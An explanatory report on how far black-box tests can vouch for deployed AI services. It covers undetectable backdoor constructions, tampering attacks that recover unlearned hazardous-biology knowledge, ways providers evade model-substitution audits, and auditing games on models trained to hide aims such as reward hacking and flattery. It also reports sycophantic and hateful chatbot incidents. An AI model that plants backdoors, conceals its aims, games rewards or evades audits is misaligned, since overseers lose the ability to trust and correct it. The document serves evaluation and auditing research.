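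Testers can get more out of each prompt by measuring how close it came to causing a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a forbidden answer. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to much larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, most of the experiments used the model's output probabilities, which someone testing a service doesn't normally see. The method also assumes that later prompts resemble the test prompts.

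### When real inputs differ from test inputs

The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on the kind of input that the testers sampled. Suppose the CV screener misreads every CV in an unusual two-column layout. If one in 30,000 CVs in the sampled population has that layout, 3,000 tests have only about a 10% chance of including one. But a college may give all its students a template with that layout, and an employer that recruits there may receive hundreds of them, so the bound does not apply to the CVs this employer receives.

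*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. If the inputs that trigger a failure make up a share ε of the test distribution, testers need ln(1/η)/ε random tests to find one with probability 1 − η. For a 95% chance this is about 3/ε, or 90,000 tests for the two-column layout. This number doesn't depend on how common such inputs are in real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that testers rarely drove in snow, bought by someone who lives somewhere snowy.

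A hostile user who finds one wording that works can reuse and share it, so a failure rate of 0.1% in testing may become nearly 100% for the people the testers were worried about. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known adversarial test sets with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as much as they resembled the real requests. That comparison covers ordinary use, and there seems to be no large public collection of real attacks to compare with.

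Skilled attackers working for the tester can help here, to the extent that their attacks succeed more often against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because the campaign fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones. To know the 90% figure, testers have to try the campaign on a model they know to be unsafe.

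Passing a test of a service is weak evidence about the model inside it. To draw a conclusion about the model, testers would have to see how often an unsafe model passes behind the same safeguards. The better the safeguards work, the closer that rate will be to a safe model's, and the less a pass helps distinguish the two.

### Passes and failures

Failing a test can be more conclusive than passing one. If a tester changes only the name on a CV and the screener repeatedly changes its recommendation, the service can discriminate by name, even if it passes every later test. But a thousand passes don't rule out discrimination in a case nobody tried.

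But the failure shows only that some part of the service introduced the difference and no later part removed it. The cause may be in the model, the employer's criteria or the search software. Sending the model the exact text it received from the wrapper would show whether the model can reproduce the fault by itself, although the cause may still be in that text.

A pass can be stronger evidence than a failure about how *often* something goes wrong. Kaur compares the hypotheses that a model fails 1% of the time and 0.5% of the time, which predict about five and about three failures over 520 prompts. A clean run multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by nearly 14. A single failure also favours the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because it is fewer than either hypothesis predicts. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and a single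 failure is stronger evidence. The asymmetry between failures and passes is therefore most important for rare and serious harms, where even one occurrence matters.

### From a safe model to a safe service

A failed test of a service may show more about the model inside it than a passed test does. It does if the wrapper only blocks answers, because the service then can't give forbidden answers more often than the model would alone. The service's rate is q = p(1 − b), where p is the model's rate and b is the fraction of forbidden answers blocked, so q can't exceed p. But most wrappers also change what the model receives, which could lead it to give forbidden answers it wouldn't give alone.

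*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) examined how safety changes with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents and adds them to the request. On its own, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time. With retrieved documents that were themselves safe, the rate was 7.9%. In one case, a model turned a document about how police use GPS trackers to follow vehicles into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. Someone who had checked the model and the documents separately could have approved both.

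Filtering the input can also do harm. Suppose the recruitment firm removes every mention of parental leave from CVs so that the model can't penalise it. An applicant who took a year's leave now has an unexplained gap, and a model that would have treated the leave fairly may mark them down for the gap.

The earlier problem of unfamiliar inputs applies here too, because the wrapper sends the model different inputs from the ones its testers sampled. Tools add another risk, because text that is harmless on a screen may delete a file when software runs it as a command. It is therefore safest to apply the model's test results to the service when the wrapper does little except block inputs or outputs, or when the model's testers used the same instructions, documents and tools as the service.

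### Backdoors that tests cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some faults can't be detected with any feasible number of queries. One such fault is a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their details, such as asking to borrow a few pounds more or less, that guarantees approval.

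The first construction works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and uses digital signatures. In a signature scheme, the holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't forge one. The dishonest trainer adds code alongside the classifier that checks whether part of each input is a valid signature. On almost every input the check fails and the classifier behaves normally. When the signature is valid, the added code replaces the classifier's output with whatever the trainer wants.

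A tester without the secret key can't find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, because doing so would mean forging a signature. The proof assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing power and that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography also depends on the existence of one-way functions. The rule of three still holds for ordinary inputs, where the failure rate is close to zero, but the attacker doesn't use ordinary inputs.

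The signature check could just as well be in the wrapper, and queries to the service wouldn't reveal which part contained it. Someone who could read the weights and code might notice the check, since the construction isn't designed to hide it.

The second result concerns testers who have the weights and even the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this is a stronger guarantee because such a tester can do everything a black-box tester can, and more. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved it only for much simpler models, such as Random Fourier Features models. In these, the trainer draws the weights of a single hidden layer at random, leaves them fixed and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer follows this procedure on the correct data but draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret pattern.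 Adding the key to any input then reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the model's decision.

No efficient test can tell these weights from honestly generated ones if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper has a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, a common type of artificial neuron. That result assumes that *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting a faint pattern in a few coordinates of otherwise random data, is hard. Neither proof covers the deep networks in commercial language models.

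| | Tester has queries only | Tester also has weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered in 2022 | Any classifier | Random Fourier Features; random ReLU networks with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard, or sparse PCA is hard |
| After seeing one triggered input | A tester still can't make new ones | In the Fourier version, anyone who can compare it with the original can recover the key |

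Researchers have since extended the second result. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. They proved that telling an altered classifier from a slightly noisy copy of the original is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks, and their backdoors are undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. But their method requires a random, fixed first layer and strict limits on how much the other layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues also mention earlier work that covers language models, but by a method too inefficient for practical use.

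*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more encouraging result about attackers who can only tamper with training data, where the backdoor enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too. The result doesn't help anyone find the first examples, and it doesn't apply to a dishonest developer who sets the weights directly.

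These theorems show what a malicious trainer could do, but they are not evidence that any company has done it. They mean that extensive queries cannot establish that a classifier from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered several remedies. The customer could demand proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure, but the proof would have to cover the random numbers used, and it is harder to arrange when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because they showed how to rewrite any neural network so that standard training steps leave it unchanged. They also analysed *smoothing*, which adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, and too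 much noise makes the model useless.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a backdoor can sometimes be removed without being detected. The idea comes from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts numbers is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and you want x + y. You can pick a random number u, have the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then have it add the two results. You repeat this with new values of u and take the most common answer. To repair a model's answer to one input, the 2024 method similarly queries the model on several random inputs related to the original. Each of these, taken alone, is distributed like an ordinary input. The model is accurate on most ordinary inputs, so even if an attacker has corrupted its answer to the original, its answers to these are unlikely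 to be corrupted too.

Smoothing lacks this protection because all its queries are close to the original input, and an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. The newer method needs only queries, but it works only when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes small decision trees. Judging a CV or answering an open-ended question has no obvious equivalent.

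The repaired service still contains the backdoored model. A pass could be the correct test result for the service, but a customer who removed the correction procedure would bring the backdoor back.

### When only the service matters

One might object that users never deal with a bare model, so if the filter stops the forbidden answers, they have no reason to care what the model would have done without it.

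For some decisions, a test of the model would be a poor substitute for a test of the service. An employer choosing between two CV screeners should compare them as its recruiters will use them, on CVs like those it receives. If both make the same errors at the same rate, it makes no difference to the applicants whether the model or the wrapper is responsible. An auditor calculating selection rates also needs to test the service, as does a regulator who wants to know whether it has treated people unlawfully.

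The objection fails when the decision is about the model. A developer deciding whether to publish model A's weights needs to know about the 10%, because the filter won't come with them. So does another firm planning to build its own product on A, and an authority concerned about a fault that many services could share.

Even an employer who cares only about its own service should sometimes ask about the model. Suppose the filter stops working for an afternoon and 1,000 dangerous requests arrive. Model A would give about 100 forbidden answers and model B about one. The two services were equally good while the filter worked, but the one using model A had no other effective safeguard. The employer's reliance on the test also assumes that the service hasn't changed since it was tested.

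## Whether the tested version is the version in use

A service can change the day after somebody tests it, usually without changing its name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year there, each with new training. All were called GPT-4o, so a test report that gives only that name doesn't identify which version the tester examined.

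### The tested configuration

The *tested configuration* is the exact combination of parts and settings that produced a result on a given date. It includes the model's weights, the instructions, filters, tools and documents used with them, and the rule that routes requests to one model or another. It also includes sampling settings, such as temperature, and the numerical precision of the weights. Operators often save money through *quantisation*, which stores each weight in fewer bits and slightly alters the model's outputs. Many models also have an adjustable reasoning effort, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) is about checking whether an API delivers the reasoning effort customers pay for.

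Some changes invalidate every earlier result and others only a few.

| Change | Earlier results that still hold | Results that need a new test |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, even after light fine-tuning | None without a fresh check | All |
| Lower precision | Average accuracy, roughly, for a large model | Rare failures; accuracy of a small model |
| New instructions, tools or documents | Tests of the bare model | Behaviour of the service |
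| Extra filter that only blocks answers | Upper limit on forbidden answers | Wrongful refusals |
| New routing rule | Results for each model separately | Failure rate of the whole service |
| New hardware or serving software | Most, if nothing goes wrong | Anything that depends on exact outputs |

(European law asks a narrower question, whether a change is a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment.)

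The first row is strict because training can affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through the examples, a statistical test could already detect a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

A detectable difference may still be too small to matter. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared models with their 8-bit versions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 3 70B went from 78.2% to 77.8%, a drop few users would notice. The much smaller Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems.

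Routing can be worse than its average effect suggests. If a share s of requests goes to a second model, the service fails at the rate

q = (1 − s)q₁ + s·q₂

Suppose the CV screener's tested model misreads 2% of CVs and a cheaper one misreads 10%. Sending a fifth of the CVs to the cheaper model raises the overall error rate to 3.6%. But if the router sends the short CVs to that model, applicants with little experience face an error rate of 10%.

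Even unintended changes to a service can matter. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. The bugs went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### Checking which model answers

Several companies may sell access to the same openly published model, and their customers can't see what is running. In Gao and colleagues' statistical test, the tester sends the same prompts to a company's API and to a reference copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. Comparing single answers would not work, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

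The test needs a *kernel*, a function that scores how similar two answers are. The one that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word) or the same character. Averages of this score give the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD:

MMD = (similarity within reference answers) + (similarity within API answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

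If both sources run the same model, an API answer resembles a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other, and the MMD is close to zero. If the average similarity is 12 within one set, 14 within the other, and 10 between them, the MMD is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can pool the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, recalculate the MMD, and repeat this many times. If very few random divisions give 6 or more, the sources probably differ.

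In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, about three times out of four. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's version of one of four Llama models, in the summer of 2024. Eleven deviated from the weights that Meta had published, although the test accepted either 16-bit or 32-bit precision. No audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on one task its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers also seemed less varied than the original's, which might come from a sampling setting rather than different weights. The test can't distinguish these causes, or tell whether the change did any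 harm. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

The problem is more serious among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the developers don't sell it. It identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints audited from three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Scores for harmful answers could be lower than the official model's or nearly twice as high, so a safety paper that relied on such a service may report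 results for the wrong model. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, found that 7 of 28 reseller endpoints did not match their references.

Outsiders can usually compare a closed model only with the developer's own API. This comparison can catch a dishonest reseller, but it can't show whether the API runs the version that the developer tested before release. Outsiders can, however, find out whether the API has changed since they last tested it.

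Chauvin and colleagues found a cheap way to detect changes to the model behind an endpoint. At temperature zero a model should always choose its most probable token, but for some prompts two tokens are practically tied and the answer varies from run to run. A tiny change to the weights is enough to break the tie. The tester tries random short prompts three times each, keeps the ones that gave different answers, and records 50 answers to each as a baseline. After that, a routine check needs only three answers to each of five such prompts. Hourly checks would cost about 50 cents per endpoint a year. Over 23 days, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirmed that one of these endpoints had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

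With this method, the recruitment firm would learn that something had changed, but not what had changed or whether it affected applicants. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that this kind of tracking can't establish what the baseline model was.

### Where checks on outputs fail

Cai and colleagues studied how well such checks work against a provider that tries to evade them. Asking the model what it is was nearly useless, because models often named their family but not their size or precision, and an instruction such as "You are LLaMA" could make them give the wrong name. When trained classifiers had to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised version, they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Looking for identical text did not work either, because copies of the same model on different machines never produced exactly the same outputs.

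The MMD test did better against large models, but it failed when the provider substituted the quantised model on only some requests. At 20% substitution, it flagged a substitution no more often than its false-alarm rate of 5%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the genuine model. Token probabilities are a stronger signal, but many APIs don't release them, and the tester needs the reference weights for comparison.

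Newer tests have dealt with part of this. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects low rates of substitution with few queries by looking for answers that would be very odd for the claimed model. Partial substitution leaves a few such answers. Honest providers also alter outputs through their default instructions and sampling settings, but these tend to shift all the answers a little. The method still depends on the provider treating the tester like any other customer. The recruitment firm has an advantage here, because it can use ordinary CVs as test prompts.

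### What trusted hardware adds

Some processors can prove what software they are running, through a process called *remote attestation*. They have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or alter. When software loads, the processor computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the software changes. It then signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in. A customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one in the test report.

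Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that connects a safety test to later use of the model.

1. The developer loads encrypted weights into the sealed area, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and code. Neither side sees the other's material.
2. The test runs there, and the hardware signs a statement that links the hashes of the weights, code and questions to the score.
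3. When a customer later uses the model in another sealed area, each reply comes with a signed statement that the audited model produced it.

The prototype ran a small quantised model on ordinary processors, about 100 times slower than a graphics chip would have. That slowdown has mostly gone. Cai and colleagues measured a throughput loss of under 3% on a graphics chip with 64 simultaneous requests, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports near-zero overhead for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer NVIDIA systems that extend the protection across several chips, so large models can use it too.

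Attestation protects against substitution much better than any statistical test, but the provider has to offer it. Customers must also trust the hardware manufacturer and have an up-to-date list of approved hashes. The signature covers only what the processor measured, so if the recruitment firm's instructions and search software run on another machine, they can change without affecting the hash of the model.

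### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the model people could download.

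On 8 April LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena also promised to add the public version, which came 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the customised version had given longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. Meta replied that it experiments with many versions, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised entries. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a later interview that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's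 *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Testing Maverick's published weights was enough to catch the mismatch with the leaderboard entry. Testing a service built on Maverick would have added little. Gao and colleagues' method could have shown the mismatch with a few hundred answers from the leaderboard entry.

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers who want a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will publish, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Developers may still test several variants in private, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard. Even if 27 variants were equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors too high by chance.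 Arena therefore treats pre-release scores as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within five days, users had the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with different instructions, and the old weights again, all under the name GPT-4o.

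OpenAI said that several changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem together. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had tested both the model and the service, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it anyway.

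A test of the model would probably have caught this if it had measured sycophancy. A test of the service would have been somewhat better, because OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so attestation would have helped by showing outsiders that the weights had changed, but it would not have shown that the new version was worse.

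### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to software around the model had restored old instructions at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, and they stayed live for 16 hours. xAI removed lines one by one to find the harmful ones, which told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. Grok therefore added hate speech to threads that already contained it.

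If this account is right, a test of the model alone could not have detected the change, because the weights stayed the same. A test of the service would have caught it, but only if the testers ran it after the update and included threads with extremist posts. Even a perfect result from 6 July would not have applied to the service two days later.

Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, thinks the model's training probably contributed to the posts. She also reports that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the previous weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Testers who gave the bare model instructions like these could have learned how easily it would follow them, but not that xAI was about to use them.

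### What a test report should record

A reader can apply a result to a later version only if the report describes the tested version well enough to compare the two. For the CV screener, the record might look like this.

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The developer's dated version name, not "latest"; a hash of the weights if available |
| Precision and settings | Temperature 0, low reasoning effort; precision not disclosed |
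| Instructions, documents and filters | Full text of the firm's instructions and the employer's criteria; developer's filters on, details unknown |
| Tools and routing | Licence look-up on; one-page CVs go to a cheaper model |
| Dates | 2 to 6 March, with the time of any known update |
| Access | Queries to the service and the firm's logs; no access to weights |
| Test procedure | 600 CVs, three runs each, with the prompts, raw scores and grading method |
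| Baseline for later checks | 50 answers from the developer's API to each of five near-tie prompts |

The developer should also keep the tested version available after replacing it. Charnock and colleagues call this stable access and argue that other testers need it to repeat an evaluation independently. Without it, nobody can tell whether a different result a year later comes from a mistake in the first test or a change in the model.

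Gaps in the record limit how far the test result applies to the version in use. If the developer won't say when it changes its filters, the employer can rely on the result only for the week of the test, and should regularly repeat a smaller set of tests after that.

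## Properties that need access to weights and internals

A tester who queries a model learns only how it responds to the inputs they tried, even if they know exactly which version they are testing. This is enough for many purposes, but often not for finding out what the model could do after a little more training, whether it conceals an aim, or whether it would behave as well if it didn't suspect a test.

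### Techniques and the access they need

Casper and colleagues matched evaluation techniques to the access that each one requires. The table condenses their list.

| What the tester can use | Techniques this allows | Lowest level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Standard test sets; attacks written by hand; attacks developed on another model; automated trial and error | Black-box |
| Probabilities of output words | Searching for prompts that bring a forbidden answer closer | Grey-box |
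| Gradients | Calculating which change to a prompt would help an attack most | De facto white-box |
| Weights and activations | Attacks that alter the model's intermediate numbers; study of the mechanism behind an answer | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | Searching for dormant capabilities | De facto white-box |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above, on the tester's own machines | White-box |
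| Development and deployment information | Review of methods, data and code; tests aimed at known weak points | Outside-the-box |

A developer worried about theft could offer de facto white-box access through a controlled interface. Testers could then use every technique that needs the model's internals, while the weights stayed on the developer's servers.

Charnock and colleagues grouped these kinds of access into three levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. The levels also specify the information and time testers would get, and each level includes everything in the one before it.

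| | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access Level 1 | Queries, including to a version without refusal training; the model's raw reasoning; filters on or off | System prompt; list of safeguards; broad description of training topics | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| Access Level 2 | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; output probabilities; the filters' responses | Settings used in deployment; methods of the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
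| Access Level 3 | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning with the tester's own training objective; the filters themselves | Detailed breakdown of training data; full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Even Access Level 1 gives much more access than a customer gets. The recruitment firm that sells the CV screener can't switch off the developer's filters or query a version of the model without refusal training. At the other end of the scale, Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Most of the evidence about what white-box access adds therefore comes from models with published weights or from developers testing their own models.

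The two schemes classify fine-tuning differently. Casper and colleagues list it under white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on the tester's data as grey-box. An audit report that mentions only "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous, and it should list what the testers could do.

### Capabilities that refusals hide

Suppose a tester asks a model how to make a pathogen more dangerous and gets no useful answer. A filter may have blocked the answer, or the model may have refused because its developer trained it to. The developer may have tried to remove the knowledge from the weights, which researchers call *unlearning*, or the model may never have had it. A tester who can use only the finished service often can't tell these cases apart.

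Training a model to refuse a request doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge needed to answer it, so testers may still be able to elicit that knowledge by querying a helpful-only version with the filters off. Charnock and colleagues add that the model's raw reasoning can help testers distinguish a refusal, or apparent underperformance, from a real inability.

Testing a helpful-only version doesn't settle whether unlearning worked. To check that, testers can use *tampering*, which means changing the model's weights or activations and then testing it again. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared tampering with attacks that change only the prompt. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with published weights. They saved eight versions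 from each method and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

They then attacked every model in 11 ways, five through the prompt and six through tampering. After each attack, they measured the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the original model and four of the eight methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
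|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, because a score of 28% is close to guessing. After tampering, the model nearly regained its original score. Two of the five prompt attacks used gradients to choose their wording, so a tester with only black-box access would probably have done no better.

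Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering. Che and colleagues used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, and a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The one method that mostly withstood fine-tuning, tamper attack resistance, had badly damaged the model, lowering its conversation score from 0.78 to 0.12.

Fine-tuning more likely recovered knowledge the models still had than taught them something new. The strongest attacks used biology papers as training examples, so they could have taught the models some biology. But 128 excerpts is very little from which to learn a subject, and the best attacks brought models back to about their original score and no further. Giving the same examples to a similar model that had never learned the subject would be a clean test.

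The results matter most for models with public weights, since anyone can fine-tune them. They also matter for closed models that customers can fine-tune through an API. Che and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 on ten examples was enough to get past its refusals.

Tampering could also serve as a stress test for a closed model that nobody outside the company can fine-tune. A successful prompt attack gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, because a later attacker may find a better prompt. Che and colleagues found that the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 of the 65 when they tried private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. So if a model resists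 fine-tuning attacks, an unknown prompt will probably not make it behave badly either.

That inference comes from many variants of one small model and may not carry over to much larger ones. Adding the tampering results to a statistical forecast of the worst prompt attack also raised the correlation with the true outcome only moderately, from 0.77 to 0.83. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of tampering attacks and defences, which should make such comparisons easier to repeat on other models. It also measures how useful a model remains after tampering, which matters because a model that has stopped refusing but can no longer reason well is less dangerous than its low refusal rate suggests.

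### Concealed aims

A model may also have a hidden aim. Asking about it may not reveal it, because a model that has learned to conceal something can answer falsely. Researchers study this problem with *auditing games*, in which one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model and another group, which hasn't been told what it is, tries to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran a game with a model whose hidden objective was "reward hacking", or scoring well by exploiting flaws in how its work was graded. The model had also been trained to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it.

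Four teams are too few for a comparison of tools, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They made versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from thousands of invented documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total.

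The investigating agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. In most runs it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end, and the run counted as a success if any were right.

| Extra tool | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | Has the model continue plain text instead of answering a user | 58.0% |
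| User-turn sampling, with many generated prompts | Has the model write what the user would say next | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with many generated prompts | Forces the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the model's activations towards those of honest answers | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box tools. They probably work because the model has learned to hide its behaviour when it speaks as an assistant, and these tools take it out of that role. One hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the tool had the model write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff of different companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that use activations helped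 identify this behaviour.

Those tools did help with some of the easier models. One group of models had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in one run out of 16. With a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, it succeeded in eight runs. The labels included AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. With an *activation oracle*, a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations, it succeeded in 14 runs, but with each of two black-box tools it succeeded in 15.

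Success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its behaviour. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the white-box tools made the agent slightly worse on average. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in models with planted medical biases. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that put their bias into words more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

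A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance of one, and uses a method that would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 4.5%

With a method that would find it 22% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the agent in AuditBench could make ten guesses. In a real audit, the nine wrong guesses would be false accusations that somebody would have to investigate.

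AuditBench doesn't show that testers can do without deeper access. Its "black-box" tools need more control than most chat services give, since a service normally adds the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Its agent was also a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might make better use of noisy information about activations. Testers also don't have to choose between the two kinds of tool. *How to train your model organism* argues that evaluators should judge white-box tools together with black-box results, because anyone who can read a model's activations can almost certainly also ask it questions.

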